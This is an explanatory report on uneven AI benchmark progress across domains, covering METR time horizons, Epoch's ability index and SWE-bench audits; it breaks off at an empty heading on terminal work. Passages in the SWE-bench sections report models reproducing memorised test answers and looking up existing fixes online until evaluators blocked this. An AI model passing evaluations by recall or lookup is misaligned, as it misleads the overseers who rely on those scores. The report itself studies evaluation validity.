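# Unequal Speeds of AI Benchmark Progress Across Domains

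## What benchmark scores measure and how speeds can be compared

Since about 2020, AI systems have improved on tests of nearly every measured ability, but at different speeds. Scores in mathematics and coding rose fastest after 2024. Scores on some tests of vision, spatial judgement and physical action rose later or more slowly, though several domains that trailed in 2025 have since caught up on their best-known tests. A model's pattern of strengths and weaknesses is its capability profile. Researchers call a profile jagged when it is much more uneven than a typical person's.

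It is hard to show that one ability is improving faster than another, because tests differ in their units, their ceilings and the spread of difficulty among their tasks. Even when scores on two tests are both rising, their speeds may not be comparable.

### Benchmarks and their scoring rules

Researchers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A domain is a group of benchmarks that test one kind of ability, such as coding or visual perception. The frontier score is the best score any model had reached on a benchmark by a given date, and most charts of AI progress plot this score against time.

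Scoring rules vary by domain. Coding benchmarks mostly rely on unit tests, which are short programs that run the model's code and check the results. Mathematics and science benchmarks usually have fixed answers, such as a number or a letter, and a program compares the model's answer with the correct one. In tests of computer use, and in much of cybersecurity, the model acts inside a simulated environment and a script checks the final state, such as whether a file exists or an order went through. All of these methods make a task verifiable, meaning a program can check the answer easily and reliably.

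Writing, advice and most professional work allow no such check, so people grade the output, or another model grades it against a rubric, a written list of what a good answer contains. Mathematics sometimes needs judges too. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI solutions by the criteria they applied to human contestants. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) presents this grading as a model for future tests.

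Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, also describes in that essay how most older reasoning benchmarks were designed. They were text only, easy to grade, short enough for an expert to finish in several hours, and hard enough that experts could still beat the models. By May 2026 the institute considered this design obsolete because so many of these benchmarks were saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the ceiling for the test to separate them. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from chemistry to law, is a standard example. Frontier models have scored between 88% and 93% on it since 2024, and the newsletter Understanding AI notes that differences within so narrow a range could be random noise. Flat scores near the ceiling are therefore not evidence that the ability being tested has stopped improving.

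### Training and harnesses

Modern language models get most of their general knowledge from pretraining, the stage of training in which they learn to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. Much of the risk of contamination also comes from this stage. Contamination means that the training data contains test questions or answers, so a model can recall an answer it could not have worked out.

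Later stages include reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts many tasks, an automatic check rewards the attempts that pass, and training makes similar attempts more likely. Developers train reasoning models, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a long chain of steps before answering. The first came out in late 2024. Reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

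RLVR also complicates measurement. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, points out that any task a program can grade can also be used for training. A benchmark designer who wants automatic scoring and a fair picture of real work therefore has to build more realistic tasks than those AI companies train on, which is hard.

During a test, the model usually runs inside a harness (also called a scaffold), the software that gives it tools, memory and a way to act. A coding harness might let the model open files, run a program, read the error message and try again. The choice of harness affects the score, sometimes a lot, as do the wording of the prompt and the computing power allowed per task. If the published record on a benchmark rises over two years, part of the gain may therefore come from better harnesses rather than better models.

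### Why percentage points mislead

Suppose the frontier score on one benchmark rises from 50% to 75% while the score on another rises from 90% to 96.4%. The first gain is 25 points and the second is about 6, so the first looks about four times as fast on a chart.

The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. Going from 50% to 75% raises the odds from 1 to 3, and going from 90% to 96.4% raises them from 9 to 27, so both gains triple the odds. Comparing the reduction in failures would reverse the ranking by percentage points, because the 25-point gain halves failures while the 6.4-point gain cuts them by nearly two thirds.

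Using odds corrects for the ceiling on scores, but not for differences in how widely benchmarks' tasks vary in difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that are equally hard overall: ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. When a model's general ability rises by five points on Epoch's index, its expected score rises from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI but only from 49% to 59% on WeirdML. The odds nearly triple on ARC-AGI and rise by about half on WeirdML. This difference comes from the tests, since the gain in ability is the same. A score rises faster when a benchmark's tasks are similar in difficulty, because an improving model tends to start solving them at around the same time. The two scores alone could therefore wrongly suggest that AI was improving faster at abstract puzzles than at machine learning.

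Benchmarks also have different floors, because random guessing earns about 25% on a four-option exam and essentially nothing on a test that requires working code.

### Two common scales

To compare models across tests, researchers borrow from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Its basic formula is

chance of success = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

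Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is the task's discrimination, which sets how sharply success rises as ability passes difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. The odds of success equal e^(a(θ − b)), so a fixed step in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor wherever the model starts. Tripling the odds takes about 1.1/a points of ability, or roughly 5 points on ARC-AGI (a = 0.21) and 14 on WeirdML (a = 0.08).

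*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It treated each benchmark as one large task and used a model's average score as its chance of success. The fit estimates the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties jointly. It relies on overlap in the tests that different models took, so it can place a model from 2023 and one from 2025 on the same scale even if they have no benchmark in common.

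The result is an ability index, a score inferred statistically from many benchmarks of differing difficulty. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores other models relative to them. The index gives each model a single number, which seriously limits its use for studying differences between domains. Epoch does publish separate versions for domains such as mathematics, but warns in *Domain-specific ECI* that their scaling rules out comparisons of long-run speed. The index also needs scores between 0 and 1, so it leaves out benchmarks that rank models by head-to-head votes, which removes some of the tests that depend on human preference.

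The other common scale uses human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the time people take to do tasks that the model completes with 50% success. METR pays professionals to do the tasks, averages the times of the successful attempts, and fits a curve of each model's success against task length. The curve uses the same formula, with the logarithm of the human time as difficulty b and the logarithm of the horizon as ability θ.

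METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates that a model's log-odds of success on METR's software tasks typically fall by about 0.6 each time task length doubles. A model with a two-hour horizon should then succeed on about 86% of 15-minute tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. Task length is the time people need, so the horizon measures difficulty rather than the model's working time, and models usually finish several times faster than people.

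Time horizons make speed easy to state as a doubling time, which is how long the horizon takes to double. Kwa and colleagues found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster from 2024. METR revised the measure in November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported new results on a suite with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon had by then reached about a human work week and was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

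Equal proportional gains in time horizon are not always equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. In this analysis, difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. If other domains have similar flat stretches, the time horizon in those domains will double very quickly while models cross them, without any unusual gain in ability. Time horizons don't work as a measure where longer tasks are not harder, as METR found with questions about videos.

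### Level, speed and lag

People who say AI is "behind" in a domain may mean its level (how well models perform relative to people), its speed (how fast they are improving), or its lag (how many months it trails another domain).

One domain can be years behind another and still be progressing faster. Suppose models have an 8-hour horizon in domain A, doubling every 12 months, and a 15-minute horizon in domain B, doubling every 4 months. A's horizon is 32 times as long as B's, a gap of five doublings, so A passed B's present level five years ago, which makes B's lag five years. But B is progressing three times as fast, and if both trends hold, it will catch up with A in two and a half years.

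Real domains look something like this. In METR's 2025 comparison, horizons for computer use were roughly one-fiftieth as long as those for software and reasoning, but they doubled at a similar rate and trailed by about two years. Epoch's May 2026 essay describes visual and spatial reasoning more loosely as "growing rapidly, but from a lower base".

Level depends on a human baseline, the measured score of a stated group of people on the same tasks, so the choice of group matters. For its time horizons, METR hires skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They start each task without prior context, like a new hire, so METR cautions in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its times probably overstate how long an expert needs. An ability index has no built-in human baseline. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*,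 Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that top Epoch's index, on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

Of the three, speed seems to be the most reliable, at least for software tasks. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carrying the uncertainty in human task times through to the results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is because an error that affects every model equally raises or lowers the whole trend line without changing its slope.

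Some errors, however, affect some models more than others. METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models more than those of early ones, and the correction lowered recent results by up to 20%. The blogger could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would also distort the slope.

### Kinds of evidence and their weak points

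Studies that put several domains on one scale come closest to comparing speeds directly. Their main weakness is selection bias. METR thinks it plausible that researchers tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress within months. If so, stagnant domains would be missing from the data.

The records of individual benchmarks are much broader in coverage, and grouping the benchmarks by scoring rule can help show whether verifiable domains improved first. But a score can rise for reasons other than ability, such as contamination, a better harness, or a developer's decision to optimise for a popular test.

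Neither kind of record can establish a cause. Training experiments can, because researchers change one part of the training and hold the rest fixed, but they often use models much smaller than frontier models, so the results may not carry over. Data on where companies direct money and staff can indicate motive, but they are weak evidence of cause, because progress is at least as likely to attract effort as to result from it. Statistical studies of capability profiles look for patterns across many models' scores, and their findings depend on which benchmarks are included. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight in their method.

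Nearly all of this evidence comes from tests rather than work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that automatic scoring favours clear-cut tasks, and compares time horizons projected from the ECI with those that OpenAI and Google report from internal use. At 80% success, the projected horizons are 33 and 41 times longer than the reported ones. These ratios depend on a conversion from index points to hours, so their exact size deserves little weight. The direction of the gap is easier to believe, because OpenAI reported in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's summary, that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on the more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite.

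## Speeds compared on a common scale

The broadest direct comparison of speeds across domains is a study METR published in July 2025. METR chose nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many leading models and allowed some estimate of how long the tasks take people. It then converted the scores into time horizons, running almost no new tests of its own.

### Turning published scores into horizons

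METR used nearly the same formula as in its software study, with an added term for lucky guesses. In its standard form this is

chance of success = c + (1 − c) × σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)).

Here h is the model's horizon, t is the time people need for the task, and c is the chance of guessing correctly, such as 1/4 on a four-option question. The slope β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles.

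Where METR had scores for individual tasks, or for easy, medium and hard subsets, it estimated the horizon h and slope β together, choosing the values that made the observed scores most likely. It left a benchmark out of the main analysis if most models had slopes below 0.25. At that slope, doubling a task's length raises the odds of failure by only 28%, so length is a poor guide to difficulty. Other benchmarks had only an overall percentage, which isn't enough to estimate both h and β, so METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own software suite, and searched for the horizon that would produce the published score.

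The assumed slope matters most when scores are high. Suppose every task on a benchmark takes people 16 minutes and a model solves 90% of them. The model's horizon is about 3.4 hours if the slope is 0.6, but 57 minutes if the slope is 1.2. METR found this problem when it tried the shortcut on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems with a slope much steeper than 0.6. OpenAI's o4-mini had a high overall score, and the shortcut gave it a much longer horizon than the detailed data supported. On METR's own suite, the shortcut's estimates were within a factor of two of the full method's, and usually within 25%.

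The human times vary a lot in quality. The study's appendix gives their origin for eleven data sets:

| Data set | Tasks | Source of human times |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own suite | Software and research | Timed attempts for most tasks, estimates for about 24 of 170 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in existing code | Estimates for an engineer who knows the code |
| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | Rule of thumb: 8, 20 or 40 minutes by difficulty |
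| MATH | Contest mathematics | One METR researcher's attempts at 28 problems |
| Mock AIME | Harder contest mathematics | Assumed division of a three-hour exam |
| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science questions | Average of two experts' times |
| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer | Length of human demonstrations |
| WebArena | Tasks on websites | Recordings of people doing the tasks |
| Video-MME | Questions about videos | Length of the video |
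| RLBench | Robot manipulation | Length of demonstrations |
| Tesla FSD | Driving | Distance, at assumed speeds |

On OSWorld, MATH and Mock AIME, METR also lengthened the task times to allow for human failure. It counted the total time a series of people would spend on a task until one succeeded. On OSWorld, where the human success rate is about 72%, this adds 38% to the task times.

The effect on Mock AIME is much larger. METR assumed that the longest of the 15 questions takes five times as long as the shortest, and that a strong contestant solves the first question 98% of the time and the last one 10% of the time. On those assumptions, the last question takes about 24 minutes in the exam but counts as a four-hour task, which is longer than the exam itself. The adjustment stretches the range of task lengths from 5-fold to about 50-fold, so a model that progresses from the easiest questions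 to the hardest gains 5.6 doublings instead of 2.3. The adjustment is reasonable, because solving time alone understates the difficulty of a question that most contestants fail, but it accounts for some of the measured speed in contest mathematics.

METR did not adjust its own software suite in this way, since many people failed those tasks for reasons that would not apply to a model. It notes that leaving the suite unadjusted may make software horizons look short by comparison.

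### Horizons and doubling times in 2025

On science questions, contest mathematics and software tasks, the best models had time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these horizons doubled every two to six months. METR concluded that its earlier software result, a horizon of around 100 minutes that doubled about every four months, was not an outlier.

Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate. Inaccurate clicking may account for part of the gap. The OSWorld paper examined 550 failures and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them. But models also did poorly on WebArena, where they could read a page's underlying structure instead of looking at an image of it, so METR doubted that clicking explained the whole gap.

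Driving improved much more slowly. The horizon for Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance system, doubled about every 20 months. METR used a different method here, starting with the average distance between disengagements, the points at which automated driving stops. It took this distance from a website that pools surveys and data from drivers' apps, and converted it to time at 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways. METR then multiplied the average time by ln 2 to get the horizon, which is how long a car has a 50% chance of driving without a disengagement if disengagements come at a constant rate. An average of 100 minutes, for example, gives a horizon of 69 minutes.

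This trend covers only Tesla's system, and drivers might turn it on only where they expect it to work well. METR thinks Waymo, which operates robotaxis, is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo does not publish the data needed to calculate its trend.

METR could not give a meaningful horizon for video. On Video-MME, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% of questions about videos 30 to 60 minutes long. Extending that decline would put the length at which it answers half the questions correctly beyond 1,000 minutes, far outside the range of the test. Long videos might contain much irrelevant footage, so METR also ran GPT-4o-mini on CG-Bench, whose 3,000 questions come with the length of the segments needed to answer them. Each doubling of that length lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point, an effect METR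 could not distinguish from zero. METR suspects that a question about a long video takes about as many steps to answer as one about a short video.

In every domain where METR could fit a trend, time horizons grew exponentially or slightly faster. But only computer use had a very short horizon, so the study could not show whether weak domains generally catch up or stagnate.

### From ratios to months

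Doubling time converts the ratio between two horizons into a time lag. A 50-fold gap is about 5.6 doublings. At one doubling every four months, that makes 23 months, close to METR's own estimate that computer use trailed by about two years. The 40-fold and 100-fold ends of the range give 21 and 27 months. The assumed doubling time matters more than the exact ratio, since the same 50-fold gap would be 11 months at a two-month doubling time and 34 months at a six-month one.

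METR's software record allows a rough check. A horizon 50 times shorter than 100 minutes is two minutes. Fithian puts the horizon of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at four minutes. The software frontier had therefore passed two minutes at least two years before METR's comparison, which used data up to March 2025.

If two domains have equal doubling times, the ratio and the lag between them stay constant, so computer use could improve as fast as software indefinitely without narrowing either. On the 2025 trends, computer use would reach software's March 2025 level in about February 2027.

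When doubling times differ, the gap between domains changes quickly. Suppose two horizons start out equal, and one doubles every 4 months while the other doubles every 20. After 20 months the first has grown 32-fold and the second 2-fold, so the first is 16 times as long. The faster domain reached the slower one's present level in month 4, so the slower one is 16 months behind, and this lag grows by 0.8 months every month. If METR's figures for software and Tesla are roughly right, driving was falling further behind software while computer use stayed the same distance behind.

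These calculations assume that every doubling represents about the same progress. The flat stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes in METR's software data casts doubt on that assumption. Computer use was near the start of that range in 2025. Nobody has shown that its tasks follow a similar pattern, but if they do, computer use could get through the first four doublings unusually fast, and a two-year lag would overstate how hard it is to catch up.

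The doubling times also cover different periods. METR calculated each one from the months when the frontier horizon was within the benchmark's range of task lengths. Its LiveCodeBench data start with Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024, while its software suite covers models since 2019. If progress sped up everywhere in 2024, a benchmark with only recent data would look faster than one with a long history, even if the two domains had always progressed at the same rate.

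### Which measures sped up with reasoning models

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for such a change on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks, and a similar index for WeirdML V2, the current version of the benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch fitted eight candidate curves to each measure. One was a straight line, meaning a constant rate of progress. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. A third allowed a single break at any date. The other five bent upward by different amounts, up to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

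A flexible curve can always fit past data well, so Epoch judged the candidates by how well they predicted later results. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured the errors on later models, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Its main measure, chosen in advance, was the error over the following six months. Epoch also prepared the data in four ways, partly so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress, and its main conclusions held in all four.

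Progress on the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index had clearly sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onward. Across the three measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. It also could not isolate the cause, because developers increased reinforcement learning and the computing power used per answer within the same few months.

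WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. This exception is useful because, like the measures that sped up, WeirdML V2 has checkable answers: it asks for working code and scores it by accuracy. Epoch suggests that progress may not have sped up because recent training has not focused on the benchmark's unusual setup, in which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools. If so, progress on a benchmark with easily checked answers speeds up only when its format also resembles what developers train on. The evidence is thin because Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML V2 results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of speed hard to detect.

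Epoch cautions that its three accelerating measures are based largely on programming and mathematics, so they are not three independent confirmations of a general speed-up. The study shows that progress accelerated in these two fields, but not whether it also accelerated in writing, vision or physical tasks, for which Epoch had no comparable long record.

### Horizons since the 2025 study

METR's software horizon has lengthened quickly since then. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. By January 2026, the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours shortly afterwards. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in mid-January that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of around 40 hours. The November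 2026 figure of about a work week is near that 80th percentile, although METR measured it on a new set of tasks.

The pace has been fairly steady at its new level. Using METR's January 2026 data, *METR Time Horizons*, a post on an online forum, estimated growth of about 10-fold a year, up from roughly 3-fold before 2024. Tenfold a year is one doubling every 3.6 months, the same rate Faisal reports from METR's November update. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets, but the November figure does not yet show a slowdown.

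Updates for other domains are much less complete. METR's January note repeats the 40- to 100-fold gap for computer use and adds one physical task, making coffee in the real world, at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about 2 minutes. That is less than a hundredth of Opus 4.5's horizon on software. A single measurement doesn't show how fast the horizon is growing, so it can't be converted into a lag.

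METR's November update added tasks that require judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports, but the best models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. These ratings show improvement but do not place it on the time scale. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

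On Epoch's domain versions of the ECI, different companies can lead in different fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics. The model scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. A chart of one company's models could therefore give a different ranking of domains by speed of progress than a chart of the best model in each domain.

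### How reliable the horizons are

The longest horizons are the least certain, because METR had few long tasks to measure them with. The 95% confidence intervals ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Opus 4.5 and from 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time.

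Repeating the same tasks adds little certainty. When a model attempted a task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, according to Fithian. If the attempts were independent, as the usual fit assumes, the figure would be about 60%. Greater certainty requires more tasks, and long tasks are expensive to build and to time.

The human times are a second source of error. For 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR used until November 2026, METR relied on an expert's estimate because it had no usable set of human attempts. The other times depend on which attempts METR counts and how it averages them. METR takes the geometric mean of successful attempts, and the arithmetic mean would be about 25% higher. ErnestScribbler calculated that including failed attempts, which METR ignores, would raise horizons by 28% to 47%.

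Even if errors in estimated task lengths grew with length, they would change the long-run doubling time only a little, because METR's tasks span a roughly 10,000-fold range of lengths. Such errors could affect estimates of recent changes in speed more, because most of the longer tasks lack timed human attempts. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that a systematic error in the estimated lengths of these tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. Epoch's finding that growth in METR's time horizon accelerated rests partly on those tasks, but the acceleration in Epoch's mathematics index does not.

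The time a task takes people may also be a poor measure of its difficulty outside software. SWE-Lancer consists of freelance programming jobs with real prices, which should roughly track the hours each job takes. Yet OpenAI's o1 did not do significantly worse on the expensive jobs, and METR could not explain why. Fithian also cites Mertens and colleagues (2026), who found that human time only weakly predicted AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If that result holds up, a single time scale for all domains may not be possible, and comparing software with mathematics is safer than comparing software with office work in general.

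Selection bias affects METR's own suite too, because METR mostly builds tasks that models cannot yet do but may manage within one or two years. The 2025 study also included only benchmarks with public scores for many leading models, which leaves out work that few people test. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that are mostly missing from the study's data. The study found no stagnant domain, but because of these gaps, that is weak evidence that none exists.

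METR also expects benchmark tasks to be easier than real work in the same field. In 2025 it did not know whether this gap was a constant factor, which would leave the doubling time unchanged, or whether AI was also improving more slowly on real work. Later figures from inside OpenAI point towards slower improvement. Naam reports that between June and October 2026 the company's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. These figures cover only a few months at one company, but they are a direct sign that speeds measured on benchmarks may not carry over to the work the benchmarks represent.

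## Coding, from short functions to whole repositories

Coding has one of the fullest benchmark records of any domain, but no single test covers the whole period. As the best models approached the maximum score on one test, researchers moved to another with longer tasks. A typical task in 2021 was a function of a few lines, but by 2026 it could be a complete program that would take an engineer weeks to write.

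### Short functions and contest problems

OpenAI released HumanEval with *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Each of its 164 problems contains the opening of a Python function and a description of what the function should do, and the model writes the rest. Researchers had mostly scored generated code by its resemblance to a reference solution, which penalises correct programs that look different. HumanEval instead runs unit tests, an average of 7.7 per problem according to *Fixing Function-Level Code Generation Errors for Foundation Large Language Models* (2024).

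Scores on HumanEval use a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes every test. If c of n sampled attempts pass, the estimate for one problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Suppose 2 of 10 attempts pass. Then pass@1 is 20%, but pass@5 is 78%, so two published scores are comparable only if they allow the same number of attempts.

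In 2021, OpenAI's Codex, a model trained on code, solved 28.8% of the problems, while GPT-3 solved almost none, according to *Reactor Mk.1 performances* (2024). By mid-2024, leading models solved about 90%. But some of the programs that passed were wrong. When *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added more tests to the same problems, pass rates fell by up to 28.9%, depending on the model and the number of attempts.

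LiveCodeBench (2024) gives models problems from programming contests and checks their solutions against hidden test cases. It includes each problem's release date and keeps adding new ones, so testers can limit a model's score to problems released after its training data ends. This reduces contamination, but scores from different periods cover different problems and do not form one continuous record.

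Contest problems can have weak tests too. *Every benchmark is broken* describes a contest benchmark built by olympiad medallists. The benchmark's public test cases differed from those of the original contest site and let some incorrect solutions pass.

### Real issues from GitHub

Software engineers spend much of their time changing existing code. SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests this skill with resolved issues from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults. The model receives the text of an issue and the project's code from before the fix, and must produce a patch (a set of changes to the code).

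Two groups of hidden tests then score the patch, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Those in the second already pass, and are rerun to check whether the patch broke anything else. A patch counts only if it passes every test. In the original 2023 study, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved about 2% of the issues.

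Some of those issues were too vague to solve, and some tests rejected correct fixes. OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three reviewers for each, and in August 2024 it released the 500 that survived as SWE-bench Verified. This became the standard coding test for new models. Kaliaperumal (2026), in *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, lists these scores, to which the last column adds the odds of success:

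| Date | Model | Score | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.0% | 0.96 |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 2.6 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 74.9% | 3.0 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 3.3 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 85.1% | 5.7 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 32 |

Kaliaperumal fitted a straight line to the log-odds of 14 such scores and estimated that the odds of solving an issue grew about 5.8-fold a year. At that rate, a score of 50% (odds of 1) would rise to about 85% after one year (odds of 5.8, or 5.8/6.8 of issues solved) and about 97% after two (odds of 33.6).

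The fitted line accounts for 78% of the variation in the log-odds, but progress was uneven. The odds in the table grew about 3.3-fold a year from October 2024 to April 2026, then rose nearly sixfold in three months, an increase that takes a whole year on the fitted line.

That last jump coincides with a change of source. GPT-5.5's score came from OpenAI, while Opus 5's came from Vals AI, an outside evaluator that runs models in its own harness. Kaliaperumal labels the series as a mix of developers' own and independent results. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores improved significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its harness in February 2026 and re-ran key models. Near a perfect score, a few failures also change the odds a lot. On a 500-problem test, five more failures would lower Opus 5's odds from 32 to 24.

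### OpenAI's audits

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified seemed to have slowed, with the record rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models' limitations explained the remaining failures, OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem.

At least 59.4% of the 138 audited problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. The most common flaw was a test that required a particular implementation. In one problem from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function named "get_annotation", which does not appear in the description. A model that fixes the issue correctly but gives the function another name still fails. In 18.8% of the audited problems, the tests checked for features that were missing from the description.

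OpenAI also looked for memorised answers. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out memorised details. All three models could reproduce details of some problems or the original human fixes, sometimes word for word. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same.

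The audit makes the later scores hard to interpret. About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed, and OpenAI considered them extremely difficult or impossible to pass even for a very capable model or person. If nobody could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%. Opus 5 scored 97% on all 500 problems, failing only 15, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. It may have guessed the hidden requirements from the surrounding code, or it may have seen the answers. OpenAI found a likely case of recall in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the model mentioned in its reasoning a parameter that the tests needed and the software version that introduced it.

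OpenAI initially recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) contains 1,865 problems from 41 actively maintained repositories, with tasks that might take an engineer hours or days. Scoring again uses tests to check that the new behaviour works and nothing else broke. Models scored much lower on it at first. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 80% on SWE-bench Verified but 55.6% on Pro (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

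The frontier score on the 731 public problems then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The odds of solving a problem rose 13-fold. Part of this rise may reflect better harnesses. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), found that GPT models consistently scored higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in a plain command-line one, with gaps ranging from 4 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 25 for GPT-5. Adding 25 points to the starting score would reduce the 13-fold rise to about fourfold. CAIS also found that models could look up existing fixes in a project's stored history or online, and had to block both.

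OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro on July 8, 2026 (date from Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic*, 2026). An automated pipeline with human checks had found 27.4% of the public tasks broken, and a separate review by engineers had found 34.1%. OpenAI's own estimate was about 30%. Some tests were too strict, as in SWE-bench Verified, but others were too lenient and accepted incomplete fixes, so the flaws can raise or lower scores.

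OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result. The next day it released GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 64.6% on SWE-bench Pro, 15 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But five engineers independently reviewed each flagged task, and readers can check the kinds of flaw they found against the public problems.

### Did coding improve fastest?

The audits make the 5.8-fold estimate less reliable, but they don't show whether it is too high or too low. Tests that reject correct answers lower scores and can hide progress among the strongest models. Contamination and better harnesses inflate the measured speed if newer models benefit more from them, and nobody has measured the separate effects of all three.

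The GitHub benchmarks support the claim that coding improved very quickly, but even a clean estimate of the rate could not by itself rank coding against other domains. Kaliaperumal fitted no similar line to mathematics, vision or any other field, and the growth in odds on a benchmark depends on how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. METR's time horizons, which come largely from tasks outside SWE-bench, are stronger evidence that coding is among the fastest domains, although METR found similarly fast progress on mathematics and science questions.

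### Work in a terminal

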